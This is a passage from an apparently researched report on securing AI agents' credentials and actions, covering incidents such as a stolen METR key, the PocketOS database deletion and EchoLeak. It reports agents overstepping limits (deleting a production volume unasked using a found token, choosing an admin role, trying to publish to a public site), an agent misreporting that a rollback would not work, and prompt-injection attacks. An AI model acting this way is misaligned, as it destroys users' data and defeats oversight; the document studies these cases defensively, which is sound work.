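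A spending limit would have reduced the loss most directly. A cap of $5,000 a day would have limited the loss over three weeks to at most $105,000. But METR could not set a limit on keys of this kind, and a cap low enough to hinder a thief might also have interrupted a large evaluation. A separate key for the researcher's project, with its own small budget, would have avoided that conflict if the developer had offered one. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, but these are weaker than a cap because someone has to read them and act.

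One existing limit worked. METR gives keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, only to staff who need them, and this researcher had neither kind. A thief with one of those keys could have done more than run up usage. But the separation also depends on people storing sensitive data in the right place. In May 2026 an outside security researcher found a fault that exposed a METR database meant for less sensitive material, which accidentally contained some sensitive model data. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the fault.

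Such thefts are likely to continue because stolen AI access can be resold. Google found that the underground market for AI accounts grew during 2026 and that the average advertised price per account more than doubled, according to Biometric Update.

### The PocketOS deletion

Coding agents have caused losses even when no credentials were stolen. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted data from a production database while working in development. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

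Nine months later, something similar happened at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. This case is better documented because both PocketOS and its cloud host, Railway, published accounts, though they disagree in places.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in staging, an environment for testing changes before they go live, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete production data. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume.

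Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered the whole account, the broadest scope Railway issues, so it could reach everything in every workspace Crane belonged to. Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for an ordinary script.

The cause was agent error, with some overreach, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or look for other credentials. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the task the agent was working on. Crane also reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user requested them. Those instructions were only text in the model's input, so Railway could not enforce them.

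Crane noticed quickly and within ten minutes was publicly contacting Railway's managers on X. Neither source describes how or when anyone revoked the token. Revoking it would have protected whatever else was in the account but could not have restored the database.

The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

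PocketOS's data was eventually recovered, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. PocketOS suffered days of disruption, but not the permanent loss that Crane feared when he wrote his account.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be restricted to one environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have saved the database, but it might not have suited Crane's purpose. These restrictions limit where a token works. Abdelwahab mentions no limits on what it can do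 there, apart from the permissions that users can grant to outside apps. If Crane needed to change the live service's domains, even a correctly chosen token might have been able to delete the live volume.

Railway already kept a volume for 48 hours if a person deleted it through the dashboard, but erased it immediately if the request came from a program. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now applied to both. If that change had been made a week earlier, Crane could have undone the deletion himself, whichever token was used.

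### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. They showed that an outsider could send a worker an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the worker's questions, it could leak internal data to the outsider without the worker clicking on anything.

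Copilot was a steered agent in this case and acted as a confused deputy. The outsider needed no token because Copilot was already using the worker's access. Microsoft states that Copilot shows people only the company documents they have permission to view. That protects colleagues from each other, but it did not stop the outsider here, because the worker was entitled to see the data. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's input, including the chat history and any files retrieved for the conversation.

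INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of software flaws, rates the severity of the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot at 9.3 out of 10. There is no known loss from it, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it outside research. *EchoLeak*, a detailed case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), calls it the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. That claim is too strong for a demonstration, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. EchoLeak was more worrying than most of those because it did not require the victim to click a link.

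A victim would probably not have noticed the leak. Reddy and Gujral explain that the hidden instructions could also stop Copilot from mentioning the email, so the leak would have looked like a broken image in an otherwise ordinary answer. Researchers found the flaw before an attacker did.

In May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, Microsoft fixed the flaw Aim had reported by changing Copilot on its own servers. The fix did not involve revoking a credential, since everyone's permissions were working as intended, and customers did not have to do anything. Until the public announcement in June, they had no particular reason to restrict Copilot.

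Giving each worker access to fewer files would have reduced what an attacker could take, but it could not have solved the problem, because a finance director needs the company's accounts and also gets email from strangers. Willison argues that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

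According to Aim Labs, customers could already remove the second by setting Copilot to ignore emails from outside their organisation, although the default settings left most organisations exposed. David C's rule about dropping privileges would have had much the same effect, because an outside sender has no right to read internal files. But either measure would prevent a salesperson from using Copilot to compare a customer's latest email with the company's own price list, which might be their main use for it.

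### How common standing access is

These cases can't show how many organisations leave agents with this much access, and Pustozerova and colleagues found relatively few documented incidents to learn from. A survey by 1Password, which sells password managers and other access products, gives a rough idea. It covered 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in late May and early June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 40% of developers said they give agents persistent access to systems and secrets, which remains valid after a task ends.

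That figure is a share of developers, which may differ from the share of agents or companies. A developer who leaves one harmless read-only token active counts the same as one who leaves fifty administrator keys active. The survey suggests that access is often too wide as well as too long-lived. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved for them. About a quarter of developers also put credentials into scripts or configuration files, where an agent can find them, as Crane's did.

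Some of the other figures are easy to misread. Of all respondents, 71% said their agents can reach sensitive information, but many agents need that access, such as a support agent that looks up delivery addresses. Of the developers who use agents, 33% said their company had had a breach or security incident linked to non-human identities with too much access, but those identities include ordinary software accounts, so this isn't the rate of incidents caused by AI agents. Among developers, 47% had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions in a webpage, document, email or tool output. That resembles EchoLeak, but the figure covers unintended actions of any size and is weak evidence of how often data leaked.

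1Password has an interest in alarming results because it is building a product that issues credentials to agents. The answers are also self-reported, and some respondents may not have wanted to admit to bad practice or may not have known what their agents could reach. The survey is decent evidence that standing access is common at large US companies, but the true share could be well above or below 40%.

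Making credentials expire sooner can also cause problems. One network administrator told 1Password about a major outage in which an agent had been relying on an expired credential and nobody knew until systems failed. The administrator's company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts were doing, so it took a long time to find the cause.

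## Giving each agent its own limited, short-lived credentials

Crane's agent used a token its owner had made for another purpose, METR's agent gave a stranger a key that worked for anyone, and Drift's tokens stayed valid until someone revoked them. During 2025 and 2026, security engineers and government agencies increasingly recommended giving each agent its own identity and, for each task, a token that permits only what the task needs and expires soon afterwards. In this design, a narrower token replaces the first when the work passes to another service. Most of the components are older than AI agents, because companies already had the same problem with ordinary software.

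People still commonly share their own credentials with agents. In March 2026 a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, called this the most pressing threat to agent systems. Its members had seen people in many industries give agents their passwords, API keys and session cookies. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes the same practice. Neither source includes figures on how often it happens.

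If a manager at the shop lends the support agent her login, the agent can do everything she can, and the logs record its actions under her name. The shop also can't cut the agent off without locking her out. If several agents share a key, nobody can tell which one used it, and replacing it stops all of them.

CISA (2026) and five other agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. The agencies tell developers to make each agent a "distinct principal", with its own identity and cryptographic keys or certificates.

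### Proving which software is running

An agent has to prove its identity before it can receive a token. With workload identity, the machine running a program (the workload) confirms that program's identity. The agent then doesn't need a password, which a thief could steal and use to request tokens.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list SPIFFE as one way to do this for agents. SPIFFE is an open framework for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. In a typical setup, the process has four steps:

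1. The machine proves where it is running, for example with a signed statement from the cloud provider.
2. The agent's runtime asks the SPIRE component on that machine for an identity. The component asks the operating system which program is calling, and collects facts such as the account it runs under and the software package it started from.
3. SPIRE compares these facts with entries that the shop's staff registered in advance.
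4. If they match, the runtime receives a certificate with the agent's name and a private key that goes with it. The certificate expires quickly, often within an hour, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

The shop therefore never has to store a permanent password for the agent. ASD also recommends that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. That would catch an attacker who replaced the runtime with a different program, but not a hostile ticket, which changes the model's input but not the code. If the shop rents its model from an AI company, the proof covers only the runtime, because the model runs on that company's machines.

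ASD also recommends a registry of approved agents. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in it, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. The comparison works only for machines the organisation can inspect. METR's researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, which such a check could easily have missed.

### A token for one task

The runtime uses its certificate to request a token from the shop's authorization server. Suppose it requests read access to the orders of the customer with the broken kettle, account number 4417. The server checks the certificate, checks that support agents may read orders, and confirms that customer 4417 has an open ticket. It then creates a token, signs it and sends it to the runtime.

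The authorization server signs tokens with a secret signing key, and anyone who holds that key can make valid tokens. The order system has the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so it can verify the token without contacting the authorization server.

The customer number should come from the ticket system's record. If the model could choose the number, an attacker could write a ticket that causes it to request another customer's orders.

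NIST's draft guide to token security, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), lists the minimum contents of a token. A token must identify its issuer, the user or software it concerns, and its intended recipient. It must include the time it was issued, the period in which it is valid, and the time of the last login. It also needs a unique number, so that a recipient can detect if someone presents it twice, and a signature that covers all the other contents.

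### Five limits on a token

The shop can limit its token in five ways. The table shows how each would apply to the request for the kettle customer's orders.

| Limit | In this token | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read orders | Changing an order or issuing a refund |
| Data | Customer 4417 only | Reading other customers' orders |
| Intended recipient | The order system | Using the token at another service |
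| Lifetime | 10 minutes | Using a copy found in a log the next day |
| Proof of possession | Requests need the agent's private key | Using a copied token without that key |

A token's scope, which limits the actions it permits and the data it can reach, is often broad. A service may offer a single "refunds" permission that covers every payment the shop has ever received. NIST points to a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software request a narrower permission, such as refunding up to $40 on one payment. The narrower limits only work if the receiving service supports the standard and enforces them.

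Security engineers call a token's intended recipient its audience. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires every token to specify an audience, and a service must refuse any token that has no audience or was issued for a different one. They also say that such a token should immediately set off an alert. The alert gives the shop an early warning that something is wrong, because a correctly working agent has no reason to present an order token to the payment company.

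With proof of possession, a thief who finds a token in a log can't use it without the agent's private key. When the authorization server issues the token, it includes a fingerprint of the agent's public key. The agent signs a short message with its private key on every request, and the recipient checks that signature against the fingerprint. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is one standard for this. A thief who has taken over the agent's machine may be able to copy the private key too. If the key is stored in hardware that never releases it, the thief has to keep working from inside that machine, where the shop has a better chance of noticing.

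These limits don't help equally with the four causes of the $900 refund. The limits on recipient, lifetime and possession mainly hinder thieves. An agent that has been steered, made a mistake or exceeded its task still sends its requests to the right recipient, within the token's lifetime and with the right private key, so only the scope restricts it.

### Exchanging the token at each service

The order system has to query the delivery company to find out when the kettle arrived. If it passed on the agent's token, the token would have to be valid at both places, and a dishonest employee or an intruder at the delivery company could use it to read the customer's orders.

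OAuth token exchange, defined in the 2020 internet standard RFC 8693, avoids this. The order system sends the agent's token back to the authorization server, along with proof of its own identity, and requests a token that the delivery company will accept for tracking one parcel. The server checks that the order system may make this request and issues the new token, perhaps valid for two minutes. Someone who steals that token from the delivery company can only use it to track that parcel until the token expires.

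RFC 8693 does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The authorization server decides what to grant according to its own rules, so a badly configured server could exchange a token with few permissions for one with many. The delivery company also has to trust the shop's server, or run its own server that accepts identities from the shop. NIST mentions two specifications still in development that would help. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant builds on OAuth. Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the details of the original request along a chain of services, so that authority shrinks each time one service delegates to the next.

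Large cloud providers offer their own form of exchange. In Amazon's cloud, a program can present its workload identity and receive temporary credentials for a role, which is a named set of permissions. The credentials last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. If the program attaches a policy to its request, the credentials permit only what both the role and the policy allow. The shop could create one role for all its support agents and narrow it for each ticket to a single customer's folder. This narrowing is optional, though few programs need the whole role. Capital One's intruder also held temporary credentials, but for a very broad role.

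Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to find and call other software. Booth and colleagues note that MCP relies on OAuth for authorization and follows the draft of the next version, OAuth 2.1. Under rules added in a June 2025 revision of MCP, the agent's software must name the tool server for which it wants a token, and the tool server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. If the server needs to call another service, it must get a separate token and may not pass on the one it received.

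That last rule prevents a version of Hardy's confused deputy, in which a tool server uses one party's token somewhere that party never intended. But authorization in MCP is optional, and these rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web. A tool server on the developer's own computer normally takes its credentials from the computer's settings, and these may well be long-lived keys of the kind Crane's agent found.

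### Acting for a user or for itself

If an agent works without a particular user, such as one that counts the shop's stock every night, its token needs to name only the agent. When the support agent looks up orders for a customer, its authority should be the overlap between what the customer may see and what support agents may see.

RFC 8693 describes two ways to record this. With impersonation, the new token names only the customer, so the order system cannot distinguish the agent's request from one the customer made directly. With delegation, the token names the customer as the subject and the agent as the actor. It can also record a chain of actors. When the order system calls the delivery company, the token can list the order system as the current actor, the support agent as the previous actor, and customer 4417 as the subject. Under the standard, the recipient bases its decision on the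 customer and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only as a record.

Delegation is nearly always the better choice for an agent, because investigators can see both who made the request and which agent acted on it. The minimum token contents in Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft don't guarantee this, because they include an identifier for the user or the software, but not necessarily both.

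Refunds fall outside what the customer and the agent are both allowed to do, so the shop has to authorize them. The agent can therefore need two tokens for one ticket. It uses the first to read the order on the customer's behalf and the second, issued to the agent itself, to refund at most $40 of that payment to the original card. Separate tokens don't determine whether the refund is deserved, but they prevent the agent from moving money with the token it uses to read orders.

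The shop must also know who the customer is. Logging in to the website proves this, but if the authorization server accepts a familiar email address as proof, a stranger can get a correctly delegated token for somebody else's orders.

Giving each agent its own credentials is even harder when customers send their own agents. A customer may give a personal AI assistant their password for the shop's website, and the shop then sees an ordinary login. NIST notes that businesses have little or no control over the identities of such agents. It reports that FIDO, an industry group for login standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would tie an agent to its user. Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources out of the first phase of NIST's project.

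### Lifetime and scope in an invented example

In an invented example, a shop has 50,000 customer records, and an intruder who steals a credential can read 100 a minute. The number of records exposed depends on which ones the credential can access and how long it remains valid.

| Stolen credential | Records it opens | Time it works | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad key, withdrawn by staff | 50,000 | 40 minutes | 4,000 |
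| Broad token that expires | 50,000 | 10 minutes | 1,000 |
| Token for one customer | 1 | 10 minutes | 1 |

The number of records exposed in each row is either the number the credential opens or the intruder's speed multiplied by the time available, whichever is smaller. The 1,000 is a worst case because it assumes the intruder got the token the moment the server issued it. An intruder who stole it halfway through its life would get 500.

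A short lifetime helps most when nobody notices the theft. Staff in this example withdrew the key after 40 minutes, but METR took about three weeks to recognise that someone was using its key. At 100 records a minute, an intruder with the broad key would have all 50,000 records in 8 hours and 20 minutes. The ten-minute token would expose at most 1,000 records, even if the shop never discovered the theft.

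However, a short lifetime only helps if the intruder is slow. An intruder who reads 5,000 records a minute can take all 50,000 before the ten-minute token expires, while the token for one customer still exposes only one. The Drift thief copied Cloudflare's tickets in well under ten minutes, and the PocketOS deletion took a single request. A ten-minute token with the same permissions would not have prevented either.

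The protection also disappears if the intruder steals a refresh token, like those Drift held, and uses it to get a new ten-minute token every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, the intruder will have read 4,000 records, as many as with the broad key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore recommend extra controls when software uses refresh tokens without a person present, including registering the device that may use them and watching for signs of theft.

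An intruder who controls the agent's machine could also request a token for one customer after another, so the authorization server should check that the customer has an open ticket before it issues a token. With that check, if 30 customers had open tickets during those 40 minutes, the intruder could read 30 records. Without it, limiting each token to one customer would slow the intruder only by the time the extra requests took.

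Tokens with narrow access still need to expire. If a token for one customer's data never expired, someone who stole it could keep seeing that customer's new addresses and purchases for years.

### Protecting the signing key

A stolen signing key defeats all five limits, because the thief can create a new token with any scope, recipient and lifetime, and tie it to their own private key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a case in which foreign attackers used a signing key stolen from a cloud provider to make tokens for government email accounts, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The key should have worked only for the provider's commercial customers, but the email service failed to check which key had signed the tokens.

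This attack and others led NIST to write the guide, IR 8587, with CISA. Galluzzo and Regenscheid published the draft in December 2025, and NIST (2026) released the final version on 15 September 2026. The guide is for federal agencies and their cloud providers. Following it is voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it.

The draft recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, but allows adjustment where a system has other protections, such as proof of possession. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version also has a one-hour maximum and covers tokens that AI agents use. In the invented example, a broad token would expose 6,000 records in an hour, more than the broad key exposed before staff withdrew it. An hour is a reasonable limit for a token with a narrow scope, but the time limit alone doesn't give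 much protection.

Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that the final version is more flexible than the draft about signing keys. For the most sensitive systems, the draft required keys to be held in special hardware. The final version still requires the keys to be isolated but accepts other methods, such as a remote signing service. The draft also limited how long a key could be used, from 30 days for a key that serves many customers to a year for a system on an agency's own premises. Organisations now choose a period based on risk and document it. The recommended maximum is 90 days for the most sensitive systems and less than a year for others.

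The shop probably rents its authorization server from a cloud provider, in which case the provider looks after the signing key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how the NIST and CISA guide divides the work. The provider protects keys and issues tokens securely, while the customer sets access policies and reviews permissions. They have to cooperate when someone steals a token or a key. If the shop gives its support agent permission to read everything, the provider's safeguards won't limit what the agent can read.

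### Official recommendations for agents

IR 8587 mainly covers tokens in general, while ASD's joint guidance is specifically about agents. One of the guidance's invented scenarios involves a support agent much like the shop's. In it, a company adds an outside supplier's scheduling tool and gives it broad access at startup. An attacker compromises the tool and, because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, can reach functions that should have required a new check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

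ASD's remedy is to have a central service check identity and permission again for each request. For high-impact actions, agents should get just-in-time credentials, which the system issues only when an action needs them. All credentials should expire when the job is complete, and extra permissions for part of a task should end with that part. ASD also says that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that they should be able to delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

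Checking each request centrally conflicts somewhat with the main advantage of signed tokens, which is that a recipient can verify them alone. But when the order system accepts a nine-minute-old token, it relies on what the authorization server decided nine minutes ago, even if the ticket has closed since. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that looking up each session centrally makes it possible to end access at once but has historically been harder to run at large scale. The shop could reasonably divide its requests by risk. The order system would accept a signed token for reading one order, while the refund tool would check with the central service every time.

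ASD's basic advice is still to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out the support agent's refunds, and probably its access to home addresses. Many businesses will ignore the advice because those are the tasks they want to automate.

NIST has approached agent identity more gradually. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action. It drew more than 600 responses. In October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access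 should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should also be kept separate from its planning, so that text that changes its plans can't also widen its permissions.

NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. Its project is supposed to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. Until then, organisations have fairly consistent principles but have to put together their own implementations.

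### Costs and obstacles

Separate identities take work to manage. A company with five agents that each use six services might have managed with six shared keys. With an identity for each agent, it needs rules for up to 30 combinations, and some agents also create sub-agents that need their own identities. Someone has to remove each identity when its agent is retired, or the access remains with nobody monitoring it. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts automatically across several systems. People still have to decide what each account should be allowed to do, which is harder.

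Everything else also comes to depend on the authorization server. If it fails, agents stop working when their current tokens expire. With ten-minute tokens, the shop's support agent loses access to orders within ten minutes. The network administrator who spoke to 1Password described a smaller case, in which one expired credential caused an outage. Automatic renewal prevents most such outages, but the shop needs to monitor the renewals as well as the agents.

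Setting a narrow scope also requires someone to know what the task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Support tickets are fairly easy because most involve one customer and a handful of actions. The agent can start with permission to read and request a refund token only when it reaches the refund step. Crane's coding agent is harder to scope because fixing a fault in staging might require changes to almost anything there. A list of permitted actions would either stop the work or grow until it permitted everything. It is more practical to limit where the agent can act, giving it broad freedom in staging and no access to the live database.

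The agent could instead ask a person whenever it needs more access, but NIST warns that people who receive too many of these requests start to approve them without reading them. An agent may also have permission to read the staff rota, the sick-leave calendar and the pharmacy benefit records for separate tasks, and then combine them into an answer about a colleague's illness that its user had no right to see. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of such combinations. Token scopes don't measure this sensitivity, because each covers a single source.

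Many older services accept only an API key with access to everything. Newer ones can lack useful limits too, as with METR's model key and Railway's tokens. A company can put a gateway in front of such a service. The agent presents a narrow token to the gateway, which checks the request against the token and then makes the call with the broad key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid accept that older systems may need such intermediaries but warn that they add complexity and possible weaknesses. The gateway is also a deputy in Hardy's sense, with far more authority than the agents that call it, so a mistake in its checks would let an agent use the key's full access.

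## Limiting what an agent can do with the access it has

A token that gives access to one customer's orders for ten minutes still works when a malicious ticket has manipulated the agent using it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) measured how readily agents misuse access they legitimately hold. It tested four language models on 100 ordinary requests and tried five attack texts on each. Agents that chose one step at a time followed 90.55% of the attacks on average, while those that wrote a plan first followed 79.05%.

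Those attacks were carefully crafted, and other tests have found much lower rates. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, where 13 leading models faced 272,000 attacks. Every model complied with some of them, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, someone who sent the shop 200 hostile tickets could expect about one to work. The shop therefore needs limits outside the model, where nothing written in a ticket can change them.

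### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate program that holds a secret and makes calls on the agent's behalf. The support agent asks the broker to issue a $40 refund. The broker attaches the payment token, sends the request and returns only the result. The agent never has the token, so it can't give the token away as METR's agent did with its key.

In *Phishing the agent*, a study for Okta, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested whether agents protect the secrets they can reach. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and run commands on its owner's computer, with several models. Some agents refused suspicious requests, while others disclosed passwords or tokens. One handed over a token and then advised its owner to revoke it. Another, running on a model without the usual safety training, entered all its credentials in a web form that asked only for ordinary contact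 details, although nobody was attacking it.

Kirk and Daly show that a model's caution can fail, but they give no success rates, and some of their tests assumed that an attacker had already taken over the owner's messaging account. Okta also sells access controls. Kirk and Daly's remedy doesn't depend on how often a model's caution fails, because "agents can't expose secrets they were never given."

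Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, built a broker that also assumes the agent's runtime may be hostile. For a refund, it would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a refund of $40 for the kettle.
2. A gateway adds facts that the agent must not choose, such as which customer is logged in, and writes out the complete request in a fixed form.
3. A policy engine approves or refuses exactly that request.
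4. An executor, the only component that can call the payment company, checks that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not served before. It then makes the call.

If the agent changes the card after step 3, the approval no longer matches and the executor rejects the request. In Ma and Schmid's tests, the executor rejected all 25 kinds of improper request from a hostile runtime and accepted all four proper requests.

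SecureClaw also keeps sensitive data away from the agent. The gateway stores a document and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary, which is often enough for planning. Secrets leaked through messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacks without the reference numbers and in none with them.

A broker, like the gateways that companies put in front of older services, has far more authority than the agents that call it. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* explains that Amazon's gateway for agents runs under a single role and recommends limiting that role to the permissions the gateway's tools collectively need.

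### Permitted tools and read-only access

The simplest rule is a list of the tools an agent may call. The support agent has to look up orders, request refunds and reply to customers. It doesn't need the tool that changes which bank account receives the shop's takings. If the broker refuses every call to that tool, a hostile ticket can't get the agent to use it.

Listing the permitted tools in an agent's instructions is much weaker than enforcing the list with a proxy. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models an explicit list of permitted tools and prohibited all others, but up to 37% of adversarial attempts got through. None did when a proxy hid the forbidden tools and checked each call.

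A fixed list of tools suits an agent that does one job, but an agent that does varied work needs tools chosen for each task. Researchers often test this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and hides attacks in the data that agents read. One of its built-in defences uses a language model to predict which tools a task will need and removes the rest. In the banking tests of *The Same Zero* (2026), this filter stopped every attack but cut the share of users' tasks completed from 86.6% to 25.0%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that 6.5% of attacks succeeded against the same filter, with no loss of usefulness. Because the filter depends on the model's prediction of what a task will require, its results in one setting are a poor guide to another.

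*Least-Privilege Auditing* also tested a stricter method, which extracts a plan from the user's request and checks each tool call against it. This method cut attack success by about 93%, but at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out.

A tool list can also separate reading from making changes. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends different roles or different tools for the two. It describes how a team can lose this separation by giving an agent a broad reading role, later wanting it to fix the problems it finds, and adding write access without redesigning the role.

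*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents may only read. Across seven areas of simulated work, the success rate of attacks typed directly to the agent fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom support was an exception because its tasks rarely required a change. Agents there completed about 75% of tasks with or without the limit, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The shop could therefore use a read-only agent for delivery questions and a separate agent for refunds, and would probably lose little by doing so.

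### Rules on the contents of a call

The refund tool has to be on the list of allowed tools, but an agent can then use it for $900 as easily as for $40. A rule on the arguments checks the values in each call, such as the amount, the order and the card. Mellafe Zuvic found that three agent toolkits lack this check by default.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls outside the agent's own code. In one example, an agent requests a refund of 450 on order 12345, and the gateway checks the user, the tool and the amount. The gateway refuses a call unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

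AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* also includes a rule that doesn't match its stated requirement. The requirement is to allow refunds of $500 or less, but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. This mistake would do little harm, but a similar one that made the rule too permissive could let bad refunds through for months.

Each of these rules checks one call at a time. Nine refunds of $100 would all pass a $100 limit unless something keeps a running total, as the payment company does to enforce the shop's daily limit of $2,000. LeanGuard, a system built by Sankar and colleagues, keeps a history of earlier calls. Its rules can require the agent to look up an order before changing it, allow a change only once, or require the customer to confirm the exact action.

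They tested these rules on simulated retail, airline and telecom support, using five models small enough to run cheaply. Without the check, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the check, none took effect. The researchers also proved by computer that the program applies its rules correctly, though the proof can't show that people wrote the right rules.

*NOMOS* (2026) shows how limits on an agent's actions can fail. Its method turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's banking tests, no call that the benchmark counted as malicious took effect, but some injected payments to payees the user already knew went through, and the benchmark did not count them. In nine cases in the office tests, one model carried out deletions that the attacker had ordered.

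### Separate accounts and network limits

If a company keeps testing and production in separate cloud accounts, a credential for one gives no access to the other. The company also has to search the test environment for stray production tokens, like the one Crane's agent found.

AWS recommends two outer limits in case someone sets an agent's permissions too broadly. A permission boundary caps what the agent's role can do, even if someone later widens the role. Organisation-wide rules apply to every agent account and can forbid actions that no agent should take. The shop might use such a rule to stop all its agents from deleting backups.

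Network limits control where an agent can send data. A firewall could let the support agent connect only to the order system, the broker and the delivery company. If a ticket contained instructions to upload customer records to another website, the firewall would block the upload, whichever tool the agent tried.

But the agent also has to write to customers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that where a network permits email, an agent can still send sensitive data out in a plausible message. Allowing or blocking destinations by address can also be too crude, since a code-hosting site has public and private projects at the same address. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes checking whether each destination is public or private before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sends code there. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal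 drive failed and the agent, looking only for another way to finish its task, tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer blocked it.

Such limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that sandboxing an agent's tools is safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Human approval

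A company may want a person to approve each action that could do serious damage. Microsoft's examples are deletion, export and privilege changes. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends approval for high-impact or sensitive actions generally, which would cover large payments. Permission changes need particular care because they can remove the other limits. In another of Anthropic's incidents, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control.

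An approval should cover one exact action and work only once. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a $40 refund and use it for $900. The person approving the refund needs to see the amount, card and order from the shop's own records, because a manipulated agent could write a misleading description.

### One refund request against all the checks

Suppose the ticket about the broken kettle contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them. The table lists eight actions the agent might then try and the result of each.

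| Attempted action | What refuses it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Change the bank account for the shop's takings | The tool is not on the list | Broker |
| Open another customer's order | The token covers only customer 4417 | Order system |
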